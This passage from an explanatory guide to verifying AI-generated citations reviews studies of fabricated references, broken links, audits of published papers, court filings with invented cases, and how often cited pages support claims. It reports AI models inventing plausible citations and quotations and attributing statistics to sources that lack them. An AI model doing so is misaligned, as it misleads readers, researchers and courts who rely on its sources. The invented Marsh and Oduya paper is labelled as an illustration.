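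Such an effect can be converted into the kind of ratio used above. Suppose the numbers of verifiable details from truth tellers and liars follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 0.49 standard deviations apart. About 60 percent of truth tellers and 40 percent of liars then score above the midpoint. The ratio is about 1.5, the same as for the invented pointer, so a score above the midpoint would also raise a listener's confidence from 0.80 to 0.86. A shift of that size is useful across many cases but is weak evidence in a single one.

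The effect is larger when interviewers ask for checkable details, because truth tellers respond to the request more than liars do. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, report an effect size of 0.80 in this case. They warn that the research comes from only a few laboratories. Verschuere and colleagues point out that all 13 published reports in an earlier review had at least one of the approach's three originators as an author.

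There is little reason to expect the same pattern in models. The dilemma requires a speaker who knows that the story is false and fears a check. Models have produced many fabricated citations, with authors, year and title, which are the kind of detail that such a liar would leave out. A model asked for checkable details may supply them as readily for a false statement as for a true one. Even among people, the first meta-analysis found a smaller effect when they had an incentive to appear credible. Training on readers' approval could influence models similarly, though these experiments didn't test that.

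### Whether readers check

If readers checked often, they would soon catch a false citation. To see what readers do, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were the top results of a web search on the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

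Participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised the ratings more. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The researchers decided by chance which answers got citations, after the chatbot had written them, so true and false answers were equally likely to have them. The presence of a citation was therefore no reason to trust an answer more, but participants couldn't have known this without looking at the citations.

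Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which showed the web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings. This may be because the address disappointed them or because people who already had doubts were more likely to look, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

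*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) also reports this effect in a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations significantly raised trust in AI search results, even when they were wrong or made up. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that sources made people more confident, yet people often don't open them.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine systems. They told the students to judge the accuracy of each answer, which should have encouraged checking, but didn't mention the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25 percent on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small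 and the systems date from July 2025, but the result fits the larger experiment.

Surveys in which people report their own habits show only a little more checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos study in which one in four ChatGPT users in the UK said they click through to links. The share of people who ever check can be much higher than the share of answers they check. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42 percent of those who saw citations checked at least one, but nine in ten answers went unchecked.

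Occasional checking can be reasonable if people save it for what matters. Some of the 192 people Ryser and colleagues surveyed described doing this. One trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but 70 to 80 percent when it had to be right. But only 11 percent said they consciously adjusted their trust this way.

Readers who can't check an answer often have an explanation to judge it by. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned money for correct judgments. Participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are approximations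 derived from the published rates.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The figures in Palod and colleagues' paper only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised it only for right ones. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants saw no explanation. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences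 of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Arguments for and against did best on that measure, at 40.9 percent, and were the only ones that clearly made participants accept fewer wrong answers. A reader who can't check an answer can get something similar by asking the model for the best case against it. Still, participants who saw both sides accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

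## Checking that a cited source exists

The quickest check on a citation is finding out whether the source exists. This usually takes a minute or two, and it makes sense to do it first, since a nonexistent source can't support anything. Checking whether a real source says what the answer attributes to it is a separate step and takes longer.

### How fabricated citations arise

A model that answers from memory doesn't look up its references, and references are easy to make up because their parts come in a fixed order. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *GHOSTCITE* that the model combines author names, conferences and technical terms that often occur together in a field, so every part of a reference can be real even though the cited work doesn't exist. They collected 375,440 references from 13 models in 40 areas of computer science. The share that matched no real work ranged from 14 percent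 for the best model to 95 percent for the worst.

Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suspect that some systems combine patterns from several retrieved web addresses into a plausible new address that doesn't work. They couldn't confirm this from outside the systems.

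Some fabricated citations are wholly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reprints one from a published paper on computing education. The citation is to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", which supposedly starts on page 36 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference. No article starts on that page, and the researchers couldn't find a paper with that title. The same reference list attributes a real paper about the coding assistant Copilot to three people who didn't write it, and gives the wrong year.

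Some false citations combine details from real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these chimeric references. One cites a paper on "REPE" by Zhang, Chen and Zhao. REPE is a real method, but six other people published it under a different title at a different conference. The citation also includes a DOI with the right form and the right prefix for the publisher. A DOI is the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. Two other chimeric references each misdescribe a paper on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before publication. Both give the paper's correct arXiv number, so anyone who looks it up finds a real paper.

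People also produce false references without a model's help. They may copy one from a search engine or another paper, and 41.5 percent of respondents in a survey by Xu and colleagues admitted pasting in references without checking them. A false reference in a published paper is therefore weak evidence that the author used a model.

### The check, step by step

To find out whether the paper by Marsh and Oduya exists, the programmer should first ask the assistant for the full reference, because the two surnames, year and topic it gave are too little to search with. The programmer should then check the reference without using the model, because a model output confirming that the paper is real would be another statement to check.

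1. Open the DOI or other identifier, if there is one, and compare the title that comes up with the cited title. A mismatch is often an ordinary slip. İlter found 41 real works with a faulty identifier in the same reference lists that held 13 fabricated references.
2. Search for the exact title in a scholarly index such as Google Scholar, OpenAlex or Crossref. For US court cases, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool that takes the reader straight to the case.
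3. Compare the authors, year, venue and page numbers with the record. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, count a reference as fabricated if they can find no corresponding work, or if they find a similar one but at least two key details match no reliable source.
4. If the search finds nothing, look where the source ought to be, such as the journal's contents page for that issue or the authors' own lists of publications.
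5. Write down "found", "not found" or "could not check", and keep the last two apart. Theses, technical reports and workshop papers are often missing from the indexes, and sometimes a database simply fails to respond.

A cited work can appear in search results even if it doesn't exist. Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that lead to no publication (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026). A source should count as found only if the search result leads to the work or at least to the publisher's page for it.

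### Dead links and invented links

A link that fails today may have worked when somebody first used it, or it may never have worked. Rao and colleagues distinguish the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed, and the reader can usually read it there. If there is no copy, the address probably never worked.

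The test can wrongly fail real pages for two reasons. Some sites block automated visitors and return a 403 error for pages that open normally in a browser. The researchers left these links out of their count of failures, and 99.7 percent of those they tried in a real browser worked. The archive also has gaps, so a real page it never copied will look invented. The paper describes its rates of invented links as lower bounds, but these gaps push the rates up.

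The test was first applied to ten models and research agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links failed, and between 3 and 13 percent appeared to be invented. A Google research agent that supplied 113 links per question had the highest rate. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's research agent had archived copies, showing that they had once worked, which suggests that the agent had found them in an out-of-date search index. None of the failed links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had written the addresses from memory.

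The researchers then let three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, run the same test on their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude, and from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini.

Those final figures are somewhat too favourable. The paper classes another 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify between 10 and 20 percent of each model's links. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 unclassified links in a browser, 11 percent were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's figure. Even so, testing the links removed most of the bad ones. It helped less with GPT-5 nano, a smaller model that ran the test but kept proposing links that had just failed it.

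All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Court records give an indirect sign of how later ones compare, discussed below.

### Audits of published papers

Fabricated citations from models end up in published papers when authors don't check them. Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). They searched for each title in two scholarly indexes, then in Google Scholar if neither index had it.

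Some real references fail such a search because no index lists them or a program garbled the title. The failure rate stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. The researchers treated the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN, and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central.

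Their data stopped in August, so they extended the trend to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. This method can't identify which references are fabricated, and the estimate would include the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. But papers whose wording suggested heavier use of a language model also had more unmatched references, which supports fabrication as the explanation. The method undercounts in some respects, because it misses real titles with the wrong authors and accepts a title that several papers cite even if nobody can find the work.

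Editors and moderators stopped few of these references. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't set out to audit reference lists. The papers they rejected had 4.5 times the fabricated citation rate of accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8 percent of all the fabricated citations were in papers they accepted. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3 percent of the fabricated citations remained. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7 percent of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, which helps explain why so few were removed.

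Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a different method in an audit published in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million references that had identifiers. They compared the details in each reference with the record registered under its identifier, then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had grown to one in 458, and during the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

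The Lancet audit doesn't establish that models caused the whole increase. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive covers. They put their system's precision at 91 percent, so roughly one in eleven of the references it called fabricated would be real.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates for it differ widely. Papers in the sample used by Zhao and colleagues had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. A likely reason is that many invented references have no identifier, and the Lancet audit did not examine those. The higher figure may also include some real references that became harder to match. Both methods found a steep rise, so the evidence for the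 rise is stronger than the evidence for either estimate.

Smaller studies that checked references by hand also found fabricated ones. Sakai and colleagues confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers from the same conferences in 2025. At one computing education conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

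### How an audit produced its own phantoms

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to anything. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter went back to the data and in November withdrew the figure, reporting instead 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

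Most of the error came from reading references out of PDF files. This often lost the space after a DOI, so the program treated the DOI and the words that followed as one identifier. Because that identifier did not exist, the program reported a fabrication. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

The program had labelled 939 citations as phantoms. İlter matched 731 of them to references in the authors' source files, and none of those was fabricated. The first audit missed all 13 fabricated references, nine of them because the program had extracted nothing from the papers they were in.

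In the corrected audit, a program alone couldn't find them either. Eight of the 13 looked like slightly misquoted titles of real works, and an automatic comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. İlter found the rest by reading the entries. The new figure is also uncertain because an AI assistant drafted the verdicts and only İlter reviewed them. Its statistical margin is 0.08 to 0.25 percent.

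Zhao and colleagues are partly protected against this kind of mistake because they subtract a 2021 baseline. A program that garbles titles would have garbled them in 2021 too, so the subtraction removes any constant error. İlter's first audit had no baseline, so it lacked this protection.

### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare enough. Take 10,000 references of which 14 are fabricated, which is about İlter's rate. Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,986 real ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

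(14 × 0.95) / (14 × 0.95 + 9,986 × 0.01) = 13.3 / 113.2, or about 0.12.

About seven flags in eight would fall on real references. The result depends heavily on how common fabrication is:

| Fabricated per 10,000 references | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.3 | 99.9 | 12% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 1,400 | 1,330 | 86 | 94% |

The bottom row is close to the best model's rate in the test by Xu and colleagues, and the middle row is close to the average Rao and colleagues found for links from models with web search. A failed search should therefore make a reader much more suspicious of a reference in a chatbot's answer than of one in a typical published paper.

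Audits of published papers have also produced many false alarms. Sakai and colleagues used a program that flagged 2,950 papers for having at least one suspicious reference, and a check by hand confirmed 295 of them, or 10 percent. The confirmed share was about 5 percent among papers with one flagged reference and 61 percent among those with four, and every paper with nine or more contained a fabrication, so several failures in one list deserve far more attention than one. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530 flagged references, and the checking took a team of 16 about a month.

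The 1 percent error rate in the example is also generous. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five current tools on 104 references, of which 33 had real problems and 71 were sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. One of them, CheckIfExist, caught 31 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 34 sound ones. At those rates it would flag about 4,800 of the 10,000 references in the example, and only 13 of those flags would be correct. The test covered just three documents, whose references may have been unusually hard to match, but it is good reason to check any flag by hand before accusing an author.

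### Fabricated cases in court

In court, the other side has a strong reason to look up every case a brief cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with fabricated citations and similar material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

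One case shows how a fabricated citation can remain in a court filing despite several warnings. Masnick (2026), writing for the news site Techdirt, describes a lawsuit against Nevada brothels by lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group. After the judge dismissed claims, a local lawyer working with the group used AI on a motion asking the judge to reconsider. The defendant replied that some of the cited sources did not exist and some quotations were false. The plaintiff's side didn't withdraw the motion, and its next brief also contained misquotations.

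About a month after the defendant pointed those out as well, the plaintiff's side filed an amended motion meant to fix the errors. It still cited a case called *Cross*, which does not exist, and a real case, *Marcum*, for a point that *Marcum* doesn't address. The group's lawyers, six of whom were on the case at the time, were supposed to double-check the citations. One of them told the judge they hadn't read the brief in which the defendant first raised the problem. The judge struck the filings, refused to reconsider the earlier ruling, and ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

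The total in Charlotin's database is still rising, but the rise seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models, which would fit the results for models that test their own links. Lawyers may also have become more careful.

The recent figures may still grow as Charlotin finds older decisions. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 entries on 10 October, so the database gained 150 in about six weeks. At least 33 of those must belong to earlier quarters, since the fourth quarter has only 117. The errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often involves false quotations, which a search for the case's name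 wouldn't reveal.

These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

### What fabricated citations mean for the rule

Fabricated citations can make a statement look checkable when no source for it exists, but they are also among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

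A reference's form doesn't show that its source exists, because a false reference can have a plausible title, real people as authors and a DOI with the right prefix. But where the reference comes from does matter. Zhao and colleagues estimate that more than 98 percent of the references in papers on SSRN exist, and SSRN was the worst of the four collections, so a reference in a published paper is good evidence that its source exists. A reference a model writes from memory is much weaker evidence.

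The defendant's lawyers in Nevada found the false cases by checking, which the plaintiff's lawyers also had the opportunity to do, but they missed them. Chimeric references are harder to expose, particularly when the identifier leads to a real paper.

Existence checks also affect which errors people hear about. Researchers can use a program to search for 111 million titles, but they have no comparable way to test 111 million unsourced statements. These audits leave out false statements that have no citation, so their large counts of fabricated citations are no reason to trust uncited statements more than cited ones.

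A statement may be true even if its cited source does not exist, since a chimeric reference can be a distorted version of a real paper that supports the statement. The reader then has to find a real source or treat the statement as unsupported. In the Nevada case, the plaintiff's new local lawyer told the judge he could find no existing Nevada law for the argument that *Cross* and *Marcum* were supposed to support.

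## Checking that the source supports the statement

Suppose the programmer looks up the paper by Marsh and Oduya and finds that it is real. The assistant cited it for the statement that rows with two-digit years mostly date from before 1995. The programmer still has to find the relevant passage in the paper, compare its scope and strength with those of the assistant's sentence, and consider whether Marsh and Oduya were right.

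### A hedged finding that became a general claim

Readers can't always open a cited source, even when it exists. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page that ten search assistants had cited and succeeded with 58 percent of the addresses. Their program obeyed each site's rules for automated visitors, and failures were concentrated on forums that block such visitors, so a person with a browser would do better. Paywalls also stop people. A reader who can open only the abstract should note that they haven't seen the full text, because the limits of a finding may appear only there.

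Suppose this paper opens and contains the following passage (invented, like the paper):

> In the files of two Ontario insurers, we found 3,000 rows with a two-digit year. Of these, 1,200 were created before 1995, 800 were created later, and 1,000 had no creation date. Such rows may therefore be mainly left over from older systems.

The passage matches the assistant's sentence in topic and year, so a hurried reader would accept it. But the assistant generalized from the files of two insurers to old records and replaced "may" with "found". It also changed the denominator from the rows with a date to all 3,000 rows. Of the dated rows, 60 percent were from before 1995, but only 40 percent of all the rows were certainly that old. "Mostly" is true of all 3,000 only if more than 300 of the undated rows are also from before 1995, which the passage doesn't show.

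The passage would fully support a narrower sentence: "In two insurers' files, 60 percent of the two-digit rows with a known date were from before 1995." But the programmer can learn little about this company's table from that. If the table records when each row was created, one query would answer the question better than the paper could.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, suggest testing a statement by putting "according to the citation" in front of it and asking whether the result is accurate. *CompareDR* (2026) has stricter instructions for a model that judges citations. The judge must preserve conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications, and must count a source that covers only part of a statement as partial support. It must not count a page that fails to load as a contradiction. The judge also gives separate verdicts on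 whether the cited source supports the statement and whether the statement is true, and it may not use other sources to improve the first verdict. Under these rules the assistant's sentence gets partial support at best, even if another paper proves it.

Seo and colleagues scored 761,495 citations on a five-level scale, with middle levels for faults such as a lost qualifier. They counted the lowest two levels as failures, which made up 30.6 percent of the citations. Most of the cited pages supported either the whole sentence or none of it, so it makes sense to look for the basic claim first and compare the hedges afterwards.

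### How the chances multiply

Suppose a reader can open 95 percent of an assistant's cited sources, 80 percent of those support the statement as worded, and 90 percent of the supporting sources are right (all invented figures). Out of 1,000 cited statements, 950 have a source that opens, 760 have one that also supports them, and 684 have one that is also right:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684, or about 0.68.

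This is the share of citations that lead a reader to a correct source for the statement. The share of true statements may be higher, because some of the other 316 statements will be true even though their citations fail. Support has the most room for improvement because it is the lowest rate. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 would bring the result to 0.77, while making every source open would bring it only to 0.72.

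Each rate in this calculation applies only to citations that passed the previous step. Multiplying rates measured over all citations works only if the failures are roughly independent. In the sample from Seo and colleagues, 69.4 percent of citations were faithful to the cited page, and 72.9 percent came from a suitable type of source. Multiplying these rates gives 51 percent. Their breakdown of failures implies that about 49 percent passed both tests, so multiplying the overall rates works fairly well for this sample.

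### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support, counting only statements that need a citation. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used measures of this kind, with crowdworkers judging the output of commercial search engines. Thakur and colleagues use a similar pair of measures that give half a point for partial support.

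In one worked example, an answer has three sentences. The passage cited for the first sentence partly supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third sentence has no citation. Partial support counts as 0.5 points and full support as 1, so the total is 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

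An assistant that cites a source only for its safest sentence can have perfect precision and almost no recall. A reader who checks a few of its citations and finds them sound learns nothing about the uncited sentences. *DREAM* (2026) describes an extreme case, a research agent that scored 58.2 for factuality but only 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely linked its claims to specific sources.

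### Where human and model judges disagree

Most large tests use a model to judge support, so their results depend partly on how strict that model is. Thakur and colleagues compared human assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems entered in a 2024 competition. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. The human and the model agreed on 56 percent of the 6,742 pairs that people judged from scratch. The human assessors chose "no support" for 35 percent of these pairs and GPT-4o for 18 percent. If partial support counts as half a point, the same citations score 0.53 overall with the human labels and 0.64 with GPT-4o's.

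The human labels weren't always better than GPT-4o's. Another person reread a sample of the disagreements from this group and agreed with GPT-4o in 51 percent of cases and with the original assessor in 31 percent. Some assessors had missed a supporting line in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o had treated police and security specialists as the same thing and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence.

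Later comparisons also found that models are often more lenient than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim in 69 percent of cases. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher didn't. But leniency depends on the judge and its instructions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

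Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted errors in a long report to see which ones eight model judges would catch. One planted claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. The judges had statistically similar accuracy on support, though some passed citations much more readily than others. Six models, including two of the judges, had helped to label the report and had disagreed with one another on 115 of the support decisions. On those decisions, each of the six matched the human reviewer only 43 to 67 percent of the time.

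Agreement was higher in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where each clinical claim came with a verbatim quotation. Two annotators and a model judge labelled 70 claims, and each pair of raters agreed on 89 to 91 percent of them. The material was different, so the quotations may not fully explain the higher agreement. A reader who asks an assistant for the exact sentence it relies on has much less text to search, but should still find that sentence in the source and read the text around it, which may contain a limit such as "in two insurers' files".

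### What tests of research agents found

A research agent runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had specialists write 100 research tasks. A Gemini model then paired each statement in an agent's report with its cited web page and judged whether the page supported it. It judged 90 percent of the citations from Perplexity's agent to be supported, and 81 percent of those from Google's. But Google's agent gave about 111 supported citations per report, compared with 31 for Perplexity's. At those rates, a report from Google's agent would also contain roughly 25 unsupported citations, and one from Perplexity's about three.

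In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found much lower support. For all eleven commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model, with a median of 54 percent. Replacing the invented 0.80 with that median changes the result of the earlier calculation from 0.68 to 0.46.

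The scoring probably explains part of this drop. Onweller and colleagues' program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge counts uncertain cases as failures. So some of the failures may be sentences the citation was not meant to cover. A person reading a paragraph with a single citation at the end also has difficulty telling which sentences it covers, but can ask the assistant for a citation after each sentence.

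In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall in three open-source systems, each made up of several agents. Some agents search, some write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. For every unsupported sentence in a report, the researchers worked backwards through the agents' inputs and outputs to find where the error began.

In the best of the three systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Only about 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, meaning statements that the agent's own input didn't support. In the rest, the agent had material that supported the sentence but omitted a citation, cited too little, or relied on uncited notes. So when a statement in an AI-Q report fails a support check, it is often worth looking for a better source. In TrajectoryKit,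 which ran on a much smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them.

The researchers then replaced the notes that AI-Q's orchestrator received with extracts from the original pages. Precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent and recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The recall gains are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. The method for classifying errors is also inexact. It matched human verdicts on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

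The "citation quality" score in *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) awards points for citing primary documents and deducts points for faults, which is different from measuring whether a source supports the statement. Seven systems scored between 42 and 65 percent on it, and Perplexity's scored highest. Nine of the ten authors work at Perplexity, and the tasks come from its users' requests. The leading system's overall score also depended on the judge. It was 70.5 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4 percent with GPT-5.2, although the system came first with both.

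| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Cited statements that the page supports | 78–90% for four research agents |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations above the two lowest levels of faithfulness | 55–88% for ten search assistants |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims that the cited page supports, with uncertain cases failed | 39–77% for eleven commercial models |
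| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing a citation whose citations support them | 7–59% for three open-source systems |
| Zhong and colleagues | Weighted points, mostly for citing primary documents | 42–65% for seven systems |

The first three rows measure forms of precision and the fourth measures recall, so the table can't rank the systems or show a trend from 2025 to 2026. But unsupported citations were common under every scoring method. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

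Test results also differ on whether longer research makes citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But Seo and colleagues found that faithfulness failures fell from 35 to 28 percent as the number of citations in an answer grew. Both results could be right, since the first concerns how much a model searches and the second how much it cites. Readers can infer little about support from the length of a reference list alone.

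### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model may write a statement from memory and then cite a page that happens to support it. Such a citation is correct but not faithful, because the model did not rely on the source. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) cites Wallat and colleagues (2024) for this distinction.

If a reader only wants to know whether a statement is true, a page found after it was written can be just as good as one that influenced the model. But if five pages in a hundred contain a false claim, a search for support for that claim will tend to find those five. The reader can reduce this risk by searching for the question ("When were two-digit years common?") instead of the assistant's answer. Whether the source influenced the model matters more when the assistant gives it as a reason, as in "because Marsh and Oduya recommend it", and checking that the source supports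 the statement can't settle whether it did.

Some systems add citations after writing the text. Onweller and colleagues report that Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared this method with citing during writing and found a consistent trade-off between how much of the text had citations and how often those citations were correct.

Selvam and Ghosh tested what affects a model's choice between two pages that support the same fact. They saved GPT-5.4's searches for 113 such pairs and had it write the answers again, changing only how one page was written or which page came first. When the page had headings and lists instead of continuous prose, it received about half a citation more per answer, and the competing page lost almost none. In one case, a page on passport rules went from no citations to three or four. The rewriting also changed some wording, so formatting may not be the only cause. Even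 with nothing changed, 15 percent of the model's decisions about whether to cite a page at all differed on a second run. The experiment can't show which page the model relied on, but it does show that a missing citation is weak evidence of how well a page supports the fact.

A more direct test of whether an assistant used a source is to remove the source and ask again. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (*MuninAI*, 2026) did this with a research assistant that answers from a group's collection of papers. With two of its models, the assistant declined about nine in ten of the questions it had answered correctly before they removed the paper containing the answer. With a smaller model, it declined about eight in ten. Most of those correct answers had therefore depended on having the paper. Ordinary readers can rarely run this test, but a log of the pages an assistant opened is a partial substitute.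 If the assistant first opened a cited page after writing the statement, it added the citation afterwards.

### Sources that support the statement but are wrong

None of the tests in the table measures how often a supporting source is wrong, which is the last rate in the calculation above. Seo and colleagues come closest. They checked whether each type of source suits the subject and found that 27.1 percent of citations came from unsuitable types, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. This isn't an error rate, since a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date.

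The models that represented their sources most faithfully often chose less suitable ones. Haiku, a small Claude model, failed on faithfulness in only 12.3 percent of its citations, but 30.1 percent of them were to unsuitable types of source. GPT-5 failed on faithfulness in 42.3 percent and cited unsuitable types of source in 8.0 percent. A model can therefore score well for support by accurately repeating poor pages, and readers who check only whether the page agrees with the answer won't notice.

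By Goldman's calculation, a second page that only repeats the first adds no evidence. Thakur and colleagues studied a competition that used about 12 million web documents. Removing near-duplicates reduced the collection by 8 percent, to about 11 million. That method misses copies that someone has thoroughly reworded, as reporters may do with a press release.

Models can add to this copying. Suppose someone posts the assistant's sentence about 1995 on a programming forum, and a blogger has a model turn the post into an article. Another assistant then cites both pages for the same sentence. Both pages exist and support the statement, but neither author has looked at any customer records.

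The programmer can detect this by following each page's sources back to someone who examined the evidence, and by comparing publication dates. Shared mistakes are also a clue. If the forum post and the article both misdate Marsh and Oduya's 2019 paper to 2018, one probably copied the other, and the only evidence for the claim is still the 2,000 dated rows from two insurers.

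## Checking proofs, code and reports of work done

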